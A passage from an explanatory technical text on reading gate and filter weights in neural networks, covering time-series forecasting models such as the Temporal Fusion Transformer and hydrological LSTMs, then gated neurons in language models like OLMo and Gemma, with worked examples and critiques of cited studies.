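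Because normalisation removes level and scale, the patches (102, 102, 106, 106) and (200, 200, 600, 600) both become (−1, −1, 1, 1) and give 2. In PatchTST the window is much longer than one patch, so the response depends on the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of the whole window:

$$f\cdot\frac{p-m}{s} \;=\; \frac{f\cdot p \;-\; m\sum_k f_k}{s}$$

The entries of the step filter sum to zero, so $m$ drops out. A filter whose entries don't sum to zero also responds to how high the patch is relative to the rest of the window. Dividing by $s$ affects every filter. The step from 2 to 6 gives a response of 2 in a window with a standard deviation of 2, but only 0.5 when the standard deviation is 8. The unit can therefore fail to respond to a large jump in a volatile month and respond to a small one in a quiet month.

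### Frequency response

A long filter can be hard to name from its plot, and it often helps to ask which cycles it responds to. The frequency response is the largest value the filter can give on a sine wave of height 1, over all ways of aligning the wave with the patch. For a wave with $\nu$ cycles per time step, it is

$$H(\nu)=\Big|\sum_k f_k\,e^{-2\pi i\nu k}\Big|$$

The step filter's response is 0 on a constant series and on a series that alternates every step, which matches the table. It peaks at about 1.54 for cycles of roughly five steps and falls to 0.51 for cycles of 24 steps. In hourly data, a daily cycle would therefore produce a third of the response of a five-hour cycle of the same height.

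The frequency response omits timing. The filter $(1,1,-1,-1)/2$ detects a step down and has the same frequency response as its negative, which detects a step up, so an analyst also needs to plot the weights over time. A filter over a patch of $n$ steps can't clearly distinguish frequencies closer than about $1/n$ cycles per step. With 16 hourly steps, the daily and weekly cycles are too close together, so a single first-layer filter that responds to one will usually respond to the other.

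Francis and Darr (2025), in *Interpretable AI for Time-Series*, visualised the first-layer filters of a convolutional network, which slides each filter along the series, and described sharp peaks, slow ramps and oscillations. Their method searches for the input that activates each filter most strongly. For a linear filter and inputs of fixed norm, that input has the same shape as the filter, so the pictures are essentially plots of the weights. The pictures suggest that recognisable shapes occur in practice, but convolution filters aren't gates, and a plot doesn't show whether the network relies on a shape.

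### Queries and scores

A first-layer query is a set of composite filters, one for each of its entries. Leaving position aside, $q=W_Q^\top W_p\,p$, and each row of the matrix $W_Q^\top W_p$ is a filter over the time steps of the patch. The keys have filters of their own. The query-key score between patch $p$ and another patch $p'$ is then

$$q\cdot k' \;=\; p^\top M\,p', \qquad M = W_p^\top W_Q W_K^\top W_p$$

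This is a quadratic form in the two patches taken together. For patches of 16 steps, $M$ is a 16 × 16 table. The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the weight on the product of step $a$ in one patch and step $b$ in the other.

The individual query filters are as arbitrary as the query's entries, but $M$ is the same in any coordinates. An analyst can split $M$ by singular value decomposition into a sum $\sum_r \sigma_r u_r v_r^\top$, which turns the score into

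$$\sum_r \sigma_r\,(u_r\cdot p)(v_r\cdot p')$$

Each term pairs a query filter $u_r$ with a key filter $v_r$. If the strengths $\sigma_r$ are all different, the pairs are fixed except that both filters in a pair can change sign together.

Suppose a head has one pair of filters, one for the query and one for the key, and both are the step filter. Two patches that step up give a score of 4 × 4 = 16, and two patches that step down also give (−4) × (−4) = 16. The head matches patches that move in the same direction, so it would be wrong to call its query a detector of upward steps. A constant in the query, from a bias or a position vector, can change what the query responds to, though an analyst might be inclined to ignore it. If the constant is 4, two upward steps give (4 + 4) × 4 = 32 and two downward steps give (−4 + 4) × (−4) = 0.

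### Where the derivation fails

The composite filter describes only the direct path from a patch to a gate, but in a standard transformer the first gate also receives the output of attention. If we ignore normalisation between the blocks, then for each head the gate applies another filter to every available patch and scales the result by an attention weight, which also depends on the patches through $M$. An analyst therefore has to measure how much of the pre-activation comes through the direct path.

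Position also affects gates, because the term $w\cdot w_{\text{pos}}$ has a fixed value at each position and shifts the threshold. If that value is −3, a step that gives a response of 2 has a pre-activation of −1, and the gate stays nearly closed. The same step could open the gate at another position in the window.

Some forecasting models have no linear embedding to multiply with the gate weights. The original version of Chronos, a forecasting model from Amazon, rounds each rescaled value to one of a fixed set of bins and looks up a separate vector for each bin, as a language model does for words. The direct response of a first-layer gate is therefore a table with one number per bin. These numbers can vary in any way across the bins, but the table covers only one time step, so the gate can detect a slope or a jump only with information that attention brings from other steps. Other models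 embed patches with a small nonlinear network, so a single filter describes the gate's response only for inputs close to one particular patch.

### Volatility and a bank of 64 filters

Researchers can test first-layer filters directly on simulated data, because they know the feature that the model has to work out. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Emergent Latent-State Computation under Stochastic Volatility*, trained small transformers on simulated returns of six assets to forecast volatility, the typical size of a series' movements in either direction. Each return is random noise multiplied by $\exp(h/2)$, where $h$ is a hidden log-volatility that drifts slowly in a cycle of $\omega$ steps and affects the other assets. The model receives the last 21 returns of each asset, but not $h$, and predicts the next squared return.

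Each asset is one token, so its whole 21-step history serves as the patch. The input projection applies 64 filters to the 21 returns, producing a vector of 64 numbers. The model divides this vector by its length (ℓ2 normalisation), adds a vector that identifies the asset, and passes the result through one attention head and one feed-forward block. The filters belong to the embedding rather than to gates or queries, but reading them tests the same method because any first-layer unit that reads such an embedding is built from its filters.

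Huang and Wang fitted linear probes for the next value of $h$ at every stage. With a cycle of 365 steps, the probe's $R^2$ (the share of the variation in $h$ that it accounts for) was about 0 after the projection and about 0.9 after the normalisation, and it changed little from there on. To find out which part was responsible, they tested each one separately. The numbers are medians over ten training runs:

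| What the probe reads | $R^2$, cycle of 365 | $R^2$, cycle of 730 |
|---|---|---|
| Projection, then normalisation | 0.890 | 0.921 |
| Normalisation of the raw returns | −0.004 | −0.003 |
| Projection only | −0.006 | −0.005 |

A negative $R^2$ means the probe did slightly worse than always guessing the average. Huang and Wang conclude that both parts are necessary and call the combination an explicit latent-state filter.

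The projection fails on its own because a linear filter's average response is zero whether volatility is high or low. In the simulation, a set of returns and the same set with every sign reversed are equally likely at any volatility, and the filter's response changes sign between the two. None of the 64 filters can detect volatility without a further nonlinear step, whatever its plot looks like.

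The success of the combination is harder to explain. The published formula divides the projected returns by their length and includes no constant term. Reversing the sign of every return reverses the sign of the result, and doubling every return leaves it unchanged. By the same symmetry argument, this formula could not give an $R^2$ of 0.89. A constant term in the projection would resolve the discrepancy. Suppose the embedding has two entries, a constant 1 and a filter response $u$. After normalisation the first entry is $1/\sqrt{1+u^2}$, which is 0.71 when $u$ is 1 or −1 and 0.32 when $u$ is 3 or −3. It falls as the returns get larger in either direction, as a volatility signal should. Linear layers in common software include a constant by default, so the trained model probably has one.

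If so, the failure in the ablation doesn't show that the learned shapes of the filters matter, because normalising the raw returns removes the constant along with the 64 filters. Adding a constant to the raw returns before normalising them would show whether the failure comes from losing the constant or the learned filters.

Huang and Wang also tested whether the forecast depends on the signal. They removed part of the activation along the probe's direction at a chosen stage and ran the rest of the network as usual. With a cycle of 365 steps, removal just after the normalisation increased forecast error the most. It also reduced decodability in later stages the most, though decodability partly recovered in the feed-forward block. Most later removals had much weaker effects. They conclude that the normalised embedding is the earliest stage at which the signal causally affects the forecast.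 The increase in error is good evidence that the model uses the signal at that stage. It is less certain that no earlier stage matters, because a probe finds almost no linear signal before the normalisation, so removing its direction there is a weak test.

The final layer held information that the model's output weights did not use. When Huang and Wang trained the model with squared error, a probe on that layer reached 0.879, while the output weights reached 0.754. Replacing the output weights with a probe lowered the mean absolute error from 0.873 to 0.836 for cycles of 30 steps, but only from 0.856 to 0.853 for cycles of 365. The effect on squared error was mixed.

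The simple mechanism also depends on the data. With cycles of 30 and 90 steps, the feed-forward block added substantially to the probe's accuracy. With a cycle of 21 steps, the same length as the input, accuracy stayed near zero until the model added the vector that identifies each asset, which raised it to about 1. Huang and Wang attribute this to memorising the cycle, so a near-perfect probe here is not evidence of a volatility detector. The persistence of $h$ mattered even more. In the main runs, $h$ keeps 0.999999 of its distance from the average at each step. At 0.9999, the probe's $R^2$ fell to 0.286, although a shock still takes about 6,900 steps (27 years of trading days) to fade by half. Volatility shocks in real markets usually fade within weeks or months.

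An ordinary feed-forward network recovered $h$ almost as well as the transformer (0.899 against 0.907 when both trained on a likelihood loss), so the volatility estimate is not specific to transformers. In the feed-forward network, the signal built up gradually over the layers. The estimate is spread across multiple filters, whose individual shapes are partly arbitrary because rotating the 64 outputs together leaves their overall length unchanged and the later weights can compensate for the rotation.

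### Gates designed to be read

One can build gates whose values have a meaning from the start, instead of interpreting a trained network afterwards. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known forecasting model of this kind, the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT). It gives each input variable, such as past sales, holidays or the store's number, a weight at every time step.

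The model first turns each variable $j$ at time $t$ into a vector $\xi_t^{(j)}$. A variable selection network reads all of these vectors, joined together as $\Xi_t$, and a context vector $c_s$ computed from fixed facts such as the store's location. It then computes the selection weights and the combined input:

$$v_t=\mathrm{Softmax}\big(\mathrm{GRN}(\Xi_t,c_s)\big) \qquad \tilde\xi_t=\sum_j v_t^{(j)}\,\mathrm{GRN}_j\big(\xi_t^{(j)}\big)$$

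GRN stands for gated residual network, the model's basic building block. It passes its input $a$ through a small nonlinear network to get a vector $\eta$, and adds a gated version of $\eta$ back to the input:

$$\mathrm{GRN}(a)=\mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(a+\sigma(W_4\eta+b_4)\odot(W_5\eta+b_5)\big)$$

If the sigmoid gate is near 0, the block only normalises its input and skips the nonlinear part. These gates act on $\eta$, a nonlinear function of the input, so they have no composite filter. Lim and colleagues interpret the selection weights and the attention weights but do not assign features to the individual sigmoid gates.

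The selection weights are computed before any layer that mixes time steps, so a weight at time $t$ can depend on that day's sales or holiday flag, but not on whether sales have jumped since the day before. In the TFT, a later LSTM and attention layer have to detect such changes.

Lim and colleagues recorded the weights over whole test sets. For grocery sales, past sales had a median weight of 0.324, national holidays 0.138 and the day of the week 0.007. For electricity use, the hour of the day had a median weight of 0.462 and past consumption 0.359. The results look sensible, and many users of the model read the weights as measures of importance. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Streamflow Prediction* (2023) treats them as a way to identify the variables that matter for a river's flow, and *Accelerated surrogate dynamics for dynamical, stochastic system evolution* (2026) still presents them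 as a source of interpretability.

However, most of these weights hardly vary. In traffic forecasting, the weight on the future hour of the day was 0.781 at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The weight on past grocery sales rose only from 0.304 at the 10th percentile to 0.353 at the 90th. Weights this steady are closer to fixed coefficients than to feature detectors. The weight on the future day of the month in the stock-volatility data is a better candidate, since it ranged from 0.069 to 0.913. Lim and colleagues suggest that it may reflect known turn-of-the-month effects in markets, but they did not test which days raise it.

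One ablation tested the value of letting the selection weights vary by replacing them with trainable constants and retraining the model. The loss on its 90th-percentile forecasts rose by about 4.1 per cent on average. Replacing the sigmoid gates with an ungated layer raised the loss by 1.9 per cent on average and by 4.1 per cent on the volatility data. The gates helped less than the LSTM and attention, which connect different times. Removing the LSTM or fixing the attention pattern each raised the loss by more than 6 per cent on average.

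### What a selection weight proves

The TFT multiplies each variable's processed vector by a selection weight. If the weight is 0, that variable adds nothing to the combined input at that time step. But several steps separate the weight from the variable's importance to the forecast.

The processed vectors can differ in magnitude because each variable has its own GRN with a learned scale. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of magnitude 20 contributes more than a weight of 0.3 on a vector of magnitude 5. A variable can also affect the forecast by changing the other variables' weights, since the selection network takes every variable as input. For example, the day of the week could have a weight of 0.007 and still raise or lower the weight on sales. On the grocery data, the attention weights showed a weekly pattern although the day of the week had almost no weight in the past inputs. That pattern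 may have come from the past sales themselves.

Softmax also makes the weights harder to interpret because it forces them to sum to 1. In three of the four datasets the model had only one fixed input, so that input received a weight of exactly 1.000, as it would have even if it had been random noise. If two inputs carry the same information, the model can also divide the weight between them in any proportion without changing the forecast much.

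Given these problems, learned weights are worth testing on data whose true drivers are known. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Feature Engineering for Time Series Predictors using Attention Networks*, ran such a test on their own model. They generated three independent series, each with ten random values at steps 0 to 9. The target was the sum of two averages. The first was the average, over steps 6, 7 and 8, of the larger of the series 1 and series 2 values at each step. The second was the average of series 3 over steps 1, 2 and 3.

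The model has two heads, each of which computes a weighted sum of the raw values, $\sum_{j,k}W_{j,k}(X)\,X_{j,k}$. Small networks with softmax outputs set the weights. After training, one head had weights only on steps 6 to 8 of series 1 and 2, and at each step it put its weight on the larger value. In one sample, the larger values were in series 1 at step 6 and series 2 at steps 7 and 8. In another, they were in series 1 at steps 6 and 7 and series 2 at step 8. The other head had nearly constant weights on steps 1 to 3 of series 3 and none elsewhere.

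In this test, the learned weights recovered the right variables and the right times. The first head's weights are detectors, because each one switches on when its series is the larger of the two. But the conditions were very favourable, because the inputs were independent, the target contained no noise, and the number of heads matched the number of parts in the true function. The weights also multiply the raw values directly, which avoids the TFT's problem of vectors with different scales. Wang and colleagues expect less clean results on noisy data. The test shows that input weights can identify the true drivers in an architecture this simple, but it is weak evidence about the TFT.

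### LSTM gates and cells

Numerical inputs also make LSTM gates easier to read. Ignoring the hidden state, suppose a river-forecasting model has a forget gate with a weight of −2 on normalised temperature and a constant of 3. At a temperature of −1, the gate's value is 0.993, and the cell keeps about half its content over 100 days. At a temperature of 2, the value is 0.27, and only 2 per cent remains after three days. The cell would therefore behave much like a snowpack, which holds water through the winter and releases it quickly in spring.

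Real LSTMs seem to learn something similar, although the evidence is about their memory cells. Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, trained a separate LSTM with ten memory cells for each of two river basins, one with heavy snowfall and one with none. Each model predicted a day's river flow from the past 365 days of weather. The dataset included no measurements of snow or soil water, so the researchers compared the cells with estimates of both from an established hydrological model. Several cells had correlations above 0.5 with these estimates.

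Kratzert and colleagues examined the cell that correlated most strongly with snow, using integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a chosen value. Precipitation raised the cell's value and sunshine lowered it, but only when temperatures were near or below freezing. This is much better evidence that the cell tracks snow than the correlation is, because snow has a strong yearly cycle and any cell with a yearly cycle will correlate with it. However, the detailed analysis covers one cell on one input sequence and doesn't separate the contributions of the input, forget and output gates.

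*Physics Guided Machine Learning Methods for Hydrology* (2020) also found LSTM features that corresponded to snowpack and soil water, but described the agreement as "not very high". The paper suggests that the model may need much more data, or that an ordinary LSTM may not suit the task.

Accuracy tests can't show whether a gate detects a feature that people would recognise. Heidenreich and colleagues compared four forms of gating in recurrent networks and transformers and found that gating improved all the standard recurrent models on most forecasting tasks. But a gate could improve accuracy merely by keeping information for the right length of time.

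To make the gate itself readable, Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019) changed its inputs in *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning*. Their Entity-Aware LSTM forecasts river flow in 531 basins in the United States with one network. In this model, the input gate no longer depends on the weather or the hidden state:

$$i=\sigma(W_i\,x_s+b_i)$$

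The vector $x_s$ holds 27 fixed attributes of the basin, such as elevation, dryness and forest cover. The input gate's weights act directly on these named attributes, so each input gate has one value per basin that stays the same every day. A gate value near 0 prevents new information from entering a cell in that basin, so some cells can be reserved for snowy basins, for example. The forget and output gates still depend on the weather and the hidden state.

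Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues report that basins with similar gate values are similar in ways hydrologists would expect. This supports reading the whole set of gate values as a description of a basin, but it doesn't show that each gate unit detects one property. The individual weights are also hard to interpret because the attributes overlap. Dry basins also have low rainfall, so training could split a gate's weight between dryness and rainfall in many ways with almost the same result. Comparing a gate's values across basins is more reliable than naming the gate after its largest weight.

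## Reading gate weights in language models

In a forecasting model, an analyst can plot a first-layer gate's weights as a filter over time steps. The analyst cannot make such a plot for words, but a language model's vocabulary is finite, so they can calculate how strongly each token drives a gate and rank the whole vocabulary without running any text through the model.

### Ranking the vocabulary

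Suppose a model uses RMSNorm with a learned scale $\gamma$. The gate weights apply after this scale, so the first step is to fold it in, which gives $\tilde w=\gamma\odot w_{\text{gate}}$. The analyst then takes the dot product of $\tilde w$ with every row $E_t$ of the embedding table and looks at both ends of the sorted list. If the first attention block added nothing to the residual stream, the gate's pre-activation for token $t$ would be

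$$\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\tilde w\cdot E_t}{\|E_t\|}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the vector.

Folding the learned scale into the gate weights can reverse the order of the token list. Suppose the gate weights are $(1,2)$, the learned scale is $(2,0.5)$, and the tokens "said" and "river" have embeddings $(3,0)$ and $(0,2)$. The raw dot products are 3 and 4, so "river" ranks first. The folded weights are $(2,1)$, which give dot products of 6 and 2, so "said" ranks first. Dividing by the lengths of the embeddings and multiplying by $\sqrt2$ gives pre-activations of 2.83 and 1.41. The division can also change the order, because a token with a very long embedding may have the largest dot product without being closest to the gate's direction.

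Tokens at the top of the list open the gate, and tokens at the bottom close it, so the bottom tokens are not a second feature that the gate detects. In a list for the up branch, however, tokens at both ends can produce strong activations, with opposite signs.

A list of the top 50 tokens also shows little about how selective a gate is. Some models, including OLMo, have no constant term in their gates, so every token with a positive dot product opens the gate at least slightly. If the scores in a 50,000-token vocabulary were spread evenly around zero, 25,000 tokens would open the gate, and the top 50 would be one in 500 of them. An analyst should check how far the top tokens stand out from the rest before naming the gate after them.

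### What the list covers in the first layer

The ranking is easiest to defend in the first layer, because the residual stream there contains the embedding of the current token. In layer 20, the same calculation shows how the gate would respond to a vector that the model may never produce there. For late layers, analysts often replace the embedding table with the unembedding table, which the model uses to turn its final vector into scores for the next token. The top of the list then contains possible next tokens instead of current ones. Some models, such as Gemma 2, use the same table for both, but many have two different tables. In those models, a first-layer gate should be read with the embedding table.

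Gerstner and Schütze give a few examples from the first layer of OLMo-7B, which uses SwiGLU gates. They compared each neuron's weights with the input embeddings and noted a name that the neuron responds to.

| First-layer neuron | Tokens most similar to its weights | Activates on |
|---|---|---|
| 1480 | "box" and similar tokens | Xbox |
| 1758 | famous websites | YouTube |
| 3338 | smartphones | iPhone |
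| 3872 | city names | Paris |
| 7829 | software names (gate weights less clearly) | iTunes |
| 7966 | tokens starting with "th" | Thor |

The lists agree with the responses in all six cases, which is encouraging. But Gerstner and Schütze say they picked these neurons unsystematically, for instance because a neuron responded strongly to one name, and that most of the analyses were quick. The examples show that some first-layer gates have readable weights, but not how many do, or how often neuron 3872 responds to a word that isn't a city.

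Neuron 1480 also shows why the gate list has to be read together with the other two vectors. Its gate weights point towards "box", while its up weights and output weights both point away from it. On a suitable token, the gate opens and the up value is negative. If the gate value is 1.76 and the up value is −1.5, the activation is −2.64. Multiplying the output weights by this negative number adds more of the "box" direction to the stream. Someone who read only the output weights would wrongly conclude that the neuron removes that direction.

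The list leaves out what the first attention block adds, which can be enough to change the sign of the pre-activation. Attention also changes the length of the vector, and therefore how much normalisation scales the direct contribution.

A separate problem is that a tokenizer may split a rare speech verb such as "harrumphed" into several pieces, so that no row of the embedding table represents the whole verb. At the last piece, the gate receives that piece's embedding and whatever attention has brought from the earlier ones. A gate could therefore have "said" and "replied" at the top of its list but miss many rare speech verbs in real text. Neuron 7966 may have the opposite problem, since its list suggests that it responds to "Thor" because of the spelling rather than any connection to Norse gods.

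### Comparing gate, up and output weights

In their main study, Gerstner and Schütze analyze every neuron in 12 models using only the angles between each neuron's three weight vectors. They first check whether the up weights and output weights point the same way. A neuron adds more of the direction that its up branch reads if the cosine similarity between the two is strongly positive, which they call enrichment, and reduces that direction if the similarity is strongly negative, which they call depletion.

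Their second question is whether the gate weights lie along the output weights. Only the size of this cosine matters, because the shared sign of the up and output weights is arbitrary. With 0.5 as the cutoff, the two answers give six classes:

| Up and output weights | Gate along the output (size above 0.5) | Gate not along the output |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine above 0.5 | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
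| Cosine below −0.5 | depletion | conditional depletion |
| Cosine in between | proportional change | orthogonal output |

In a conditional enrichment neuron, the gate detects a different feature from the one the neuron strengthens. In one of Gerstner and Schütze's examples, the gate detects "a verb is likely next", and the up and output weights both represent "review". When a verb is likely, the neuron strengthens whichever of "review" or its opposite is already in the stream. A proportional change neuron detects "review" with its gate and adds or subtracts "review" depending on the up value. Gerstner and Schütze call a neuron atypical when the angle between its gate and up weights doesn't match the prototype of its class.

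The models were two sizes of Gemma 2, four Llama models, two OLMo models, two Qwen2.5 models, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B. The Gemma models use GEGLU and the rest use SwiGLU, so all the results concern gated neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons fell outside the orthogonal output class, and more than 80 per cent of those were conditional enrichment neurons. The share outside the class rose to half in layers 7 to 11 (counting from 0). In all 12 models, the typical cosine between up and output weights was positive in early layers and negative at the end, so the models move from strengthening directions towards reducing them.

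The counts for OLMo-7B, with atypical neurons included, show how rare the simplest cases are:

| Class | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| orthogonal output | 192,377 | 54.6% |
| conditional enrichment | 122,347 | 34.7% |
| proportional change | 23,942 | 6.8% |
| conditional depletion | 12,483 | 3.5% |
| depletion | 847 | 0.2% |
| enrichment | 260 | 0.1% |

The first layer is the exception to the common pattern because it varies a lot between models. In Yi-6B, 68 per cent of first-layer neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. These neurons then almost disappear until layers 11 to 17, where they make up around 25 per cent of each layer. They are also common from the first layer on in the OLMo models, but appear later in most of the others. A finding about one model's first-layer gates therefore may not hold for another, even when both use SwiGLU.

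The "orthogonal output" class is broad and includes neurons that write something related to what they read. OLMo-7B's vectors have 4,096 entries, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size. A cosine of 0.3 is almost twenty times as large, yet it still counts as "orthogonal". Five of the six neurons in the first-layer table above belong to this class, although each neuron's three vectors are all close to tokens of the same kind. Gerstner and Schütze also found no cluster of neurons with both cosines near zero, and concluded that many orthogonal output neurons partly strengthen or weaken what they read.

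### Two checks for one concept

In most of the neurons Gerstner and Schütze studied, the gate and up weights are nearly at right angles. Two such vectors can still represent the same concept, which they call double checking. For example, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are at right angles, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with $(1,1)$. If $(1,1)$ is the direction for "city", the gate weights detect one aspect of it and the up weights another. A strong positive activation then requires both, which makes the neuron more selective than its gate weights alone suggest.

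The neuron can still respond strongly when the two checks disagree. If the gate's pre-activation and the up value are both 1.5, the activation is 1.84. If the up value is −1.5 instead, the activation is −1.84, and the neuron subtracts its output weights just as strongly. The response is small only when the gate is closed. With a gate pre-activation of −1.5, the activation has a magnitude of 0.41 for either up value. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that models use the negative activations. In a layer-25 neuron of OLMo-7B that responds to "Paris", both reading vectors relate to cities. When the gate opens but the up value does not indicate that the text is about a city, the output favours related readings, such as Paris as a name for the French government.

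That account is an interpretation of the weights, and the study contains no ablations. Its detailed case studies come from the last layers, and the researchers chose neurons they expected to be interpretable. The class counts cover every neuron, but a cosine doesn't show which feature a neuron detects. The counts are most useful as a warning about naming gates, because the gate's top tokens in a conditional enrichment neuron may describe the condition under which the neuron acts rather than the content it adds.

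*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) had already calculated the cosine between input and output weights for older, ungated GELU neurons. Those results don't fill the gap, because neurons that reduce what they read appear mostly in earlier layers in GPT-2 but mostly in later layers in gated models.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the same neurons reappear when a model is retrained. They compared five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed, looking for neurons whose activations were correlated over 100 million tokens. After subtracting the correlation that random mixtures of neurons would give, they found clear matches for only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized model (1.3 per cent) and about 4 per cent of those in the small one. The matching neurons usually had clear meanings. If gated models behave similarly,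 most readings of a single gate will apply only to the trained model they came from, not to the architecture in general, but Gurnee and colleagues did not test gates.

### Splitting a gate vector into channels

A ranked list can also be unreadable because the gate vector combines several concepts. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) try to separate these concepts with a method called ROTATE, which searches near a weight vector for directions that single out a few tokens. They call these directions vocabulary channels.

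ROTATE scores a direction by its kurtosis, a measure of how far a few extreme values stand out from the rest. Let $z$ be the list of dot products between a candidate direction and the model's unembedding vectors, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z)=\mathrm{mean}\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right]-3$$

A bell-shaped distribution has a kurtosis score of 0. If 10 tokens out of 10,000 had a value of 1 and the rest had 0, the score would be 995. To support this measure, Avrahamy and colleagues compared random neurons with neurons that earlier research had linked to single concepts. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90 per cent of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95 per cent in OLMo-7B. This comparison used output weights, not gate weights.

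For a gate vector $w$, the method looks for a vector $v$ of the same length that minimises

$$-\lambda\,\log\big(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(z)\big)\;+\;1-\cos(w,v)$$

The first term rewards directions that single out few tokens, the second penalises directions far from $w$, and $\lambda$ controls the balance between them. ROTATE obtains $v$ by reflecting $w$ in a plane and adjusts the plane by gradient descent. A reflection can turn $w$ into any vector of the same length, so only the second term keeps $v$ close to $w$.

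After finding a channel, ROTATE masks the tokens with the most extreme scores and searches again, up to 50 times. Without the mask, nearly every search returned the same direction. Avrahamy and colleagues also had to exclude "glitch tokens", poorly trained tokens whose extreme embeddings attracted the search. Four runs from different random starts on 50 gates found largely the same channels, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9 between matched pairs.

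In neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it, for example, one channel of the gate weights has "until" as its top token and another has "negative", so the gate opens for two quite different kinds of text, one about delays and the other about polarity. The up weights have channels for the same two themes, but their values are positive for text about polarity and negative for text about delays.

The neuron's activation reached 2.76 on code with comparison and minus signs, and −4.53 on a sentence like "it wasn't until 1817". The output weights promote words such as "negative" and "positive" when the activation is positive, and "until", "wasn't" and "waiting" when it is negative. The gate alone would fail a selectivity test for either theme, but together with the up branch it separates the two.

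### Testing the channels with generated sentences

To test whether channels match behaviour more generally, Avrahamy and colleagues sampled 100 neurons from each of two layers in two models. A language model wrote a short description of each gate channel, based on its top 50 tokens and on text where the channel was strongly present. Another prompt used the description to generate 40 sentences that should activate the neuron and 40 unrelated ones. A channel passed if the neuron's highest activation per sentence was, on average, significantly larger for the first set (one-sided test at the 5 per cent level).

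| Share of channels that passed | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| SAE entries closest to the gate weights | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Random baseline | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

ROTATE beats both comparisons in every column, but more than half of its channels in Gemma fail a fairly easy test. The test is easy partly because the neutral sentences have nothing to do with the description, so a neuron that responds to every negative word would pass as a detector of "wasn't". A small difference between averages is also enough to pass. ROTATE searches for channels without using text, but the descriptions use text, so the scores don't measure what an analyst could learn from weights alone.

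A second test measured how much of a gate's behaviour the channels cover. An automated judge read a text that strongly activated the neuron and had to pick the matching channel description from five. It was right in 49 to 60 per cent of cases with ROTATE and 36 to 42 per cent with the SAE entries, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing.

Avrahamy and colleagues also removed single channels from the gate weights. Activations fell towards zero on texts assigned to the removed channel and barely changed on others. The method partly guarantees this result, because they had assigned each text to the channel with the largest dot product. The test shows that channels divide up the neuron's response, but it did not measure whether the model's predictions depend on those channels.

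The plain ranked list did badly in a smaller comparison. Avrahamy and colleagues took the top 50 tokens for a gate as one channel, masked them, took the next 50, and so on. For 20 neurons in layers 4 and 18 of Gemma, only 10 per cent of these lists passed the sentence test, which is below the random baseline. Later lists come from further down the ranking, so the average probably understates the quality of the first list. Still, the result is a reason to distrust the method in deeper layers.

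This evidence doesn't settle the question for first-layer gates, because the tests begin at layer 2. Gemma's pass rate was already 0.47 there, so the method doesn't obviously fail near the input. But one of the paper's checks suggests that channels would mean something different in the first layer. Avrahamy and colleagues found that the top tokens of channels had a median rank of 122,302 out of 256,000 in the plain ranking of the whole gate vector, which is near the middle.

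If a token scores high on one channel but only average on the whole vector, the rest of the vector must be cancelling the channel's contribution. This may not matter in layer 18, where the gate receives a mixture built by many earlier layers. In the first layer, the main input is the token's own embedding, so a token in the middle of the ranking has a moderate direct effect on the gate. Gemma uses the same embedding table for input and output, so this argument applies to it directly. A first-layer channel could still describe what attention brings in, but its top tokens would not be a list of tokens that open the gate.

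### Adding the context back in

The attention output, which the ranked list leaves out, is hard to read from weights because each attention weight depends on all the other tokens in the window. Gibson (2025) found in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* that this dependence is weak for some first-layer heads of GPT-2 Small. GPT-2 uses GELU neurons without gates, but a gate's pre-activation has the same form as theirs, so the derivation is relevant to gates too.

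The first step splits each key into a part that depends on position and a part that depends on the token. For a fixed current token, the attention weight on earlier position $i$ is then approximately

$$a_i\approx\frac{\mathrm{pos}_i\;\mathrm{content}(x_i)}{\sum_j \mathrm{pos}_j\;\mathrm{content}(x_j)}$$

where the $\mathrm{pos}_i$ sum to 1 and describe how the head would spread its attention if all tokens were the same. The split is not exact, because layer normalisation mixes token and position. Across 100 random texts, it typically moved about 5 per cent of the attention to the wrong positions.

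The denominator makes each token's weight depend on the others. If tokens were independent draws from the same distribution, the denominator's standard deviation would be the content term's standard deviation times $\sqrt{\sum_i \mathrm{pos}_i^2}$. This factor is 0.1 for a head that spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens and 0.71 for one that splits it evenly between two. Heads with broad attention and little preference for particular tokens should therefore have almost constant denominators. Gibson used six such heads out of the layer's twelve.

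The next step replaces each denominator with its value in a single "calibration text". Gibson also treats the scale of the normalisation before the MLP as fixed for a given current token and position, and replaces the heads' six position patterns with one typical pattern. The combined contribution of the six heads to neuron $j$ becomes

$$\sum_i \mathrm{pos}_i\;c_j(x_i)$$

Here $c_j(t)$ is a number for each neuron and token, computed from the weights and the six stored denominators. The formula amounts to a weighted word count in which word order matters only through distance. Gibson calculated these numbers with "the" as the current token, halfway through the context window, and kept neurons for which at least 20 tokens had a large contribution. The threshold was low enough to keep at least 100 neurons.

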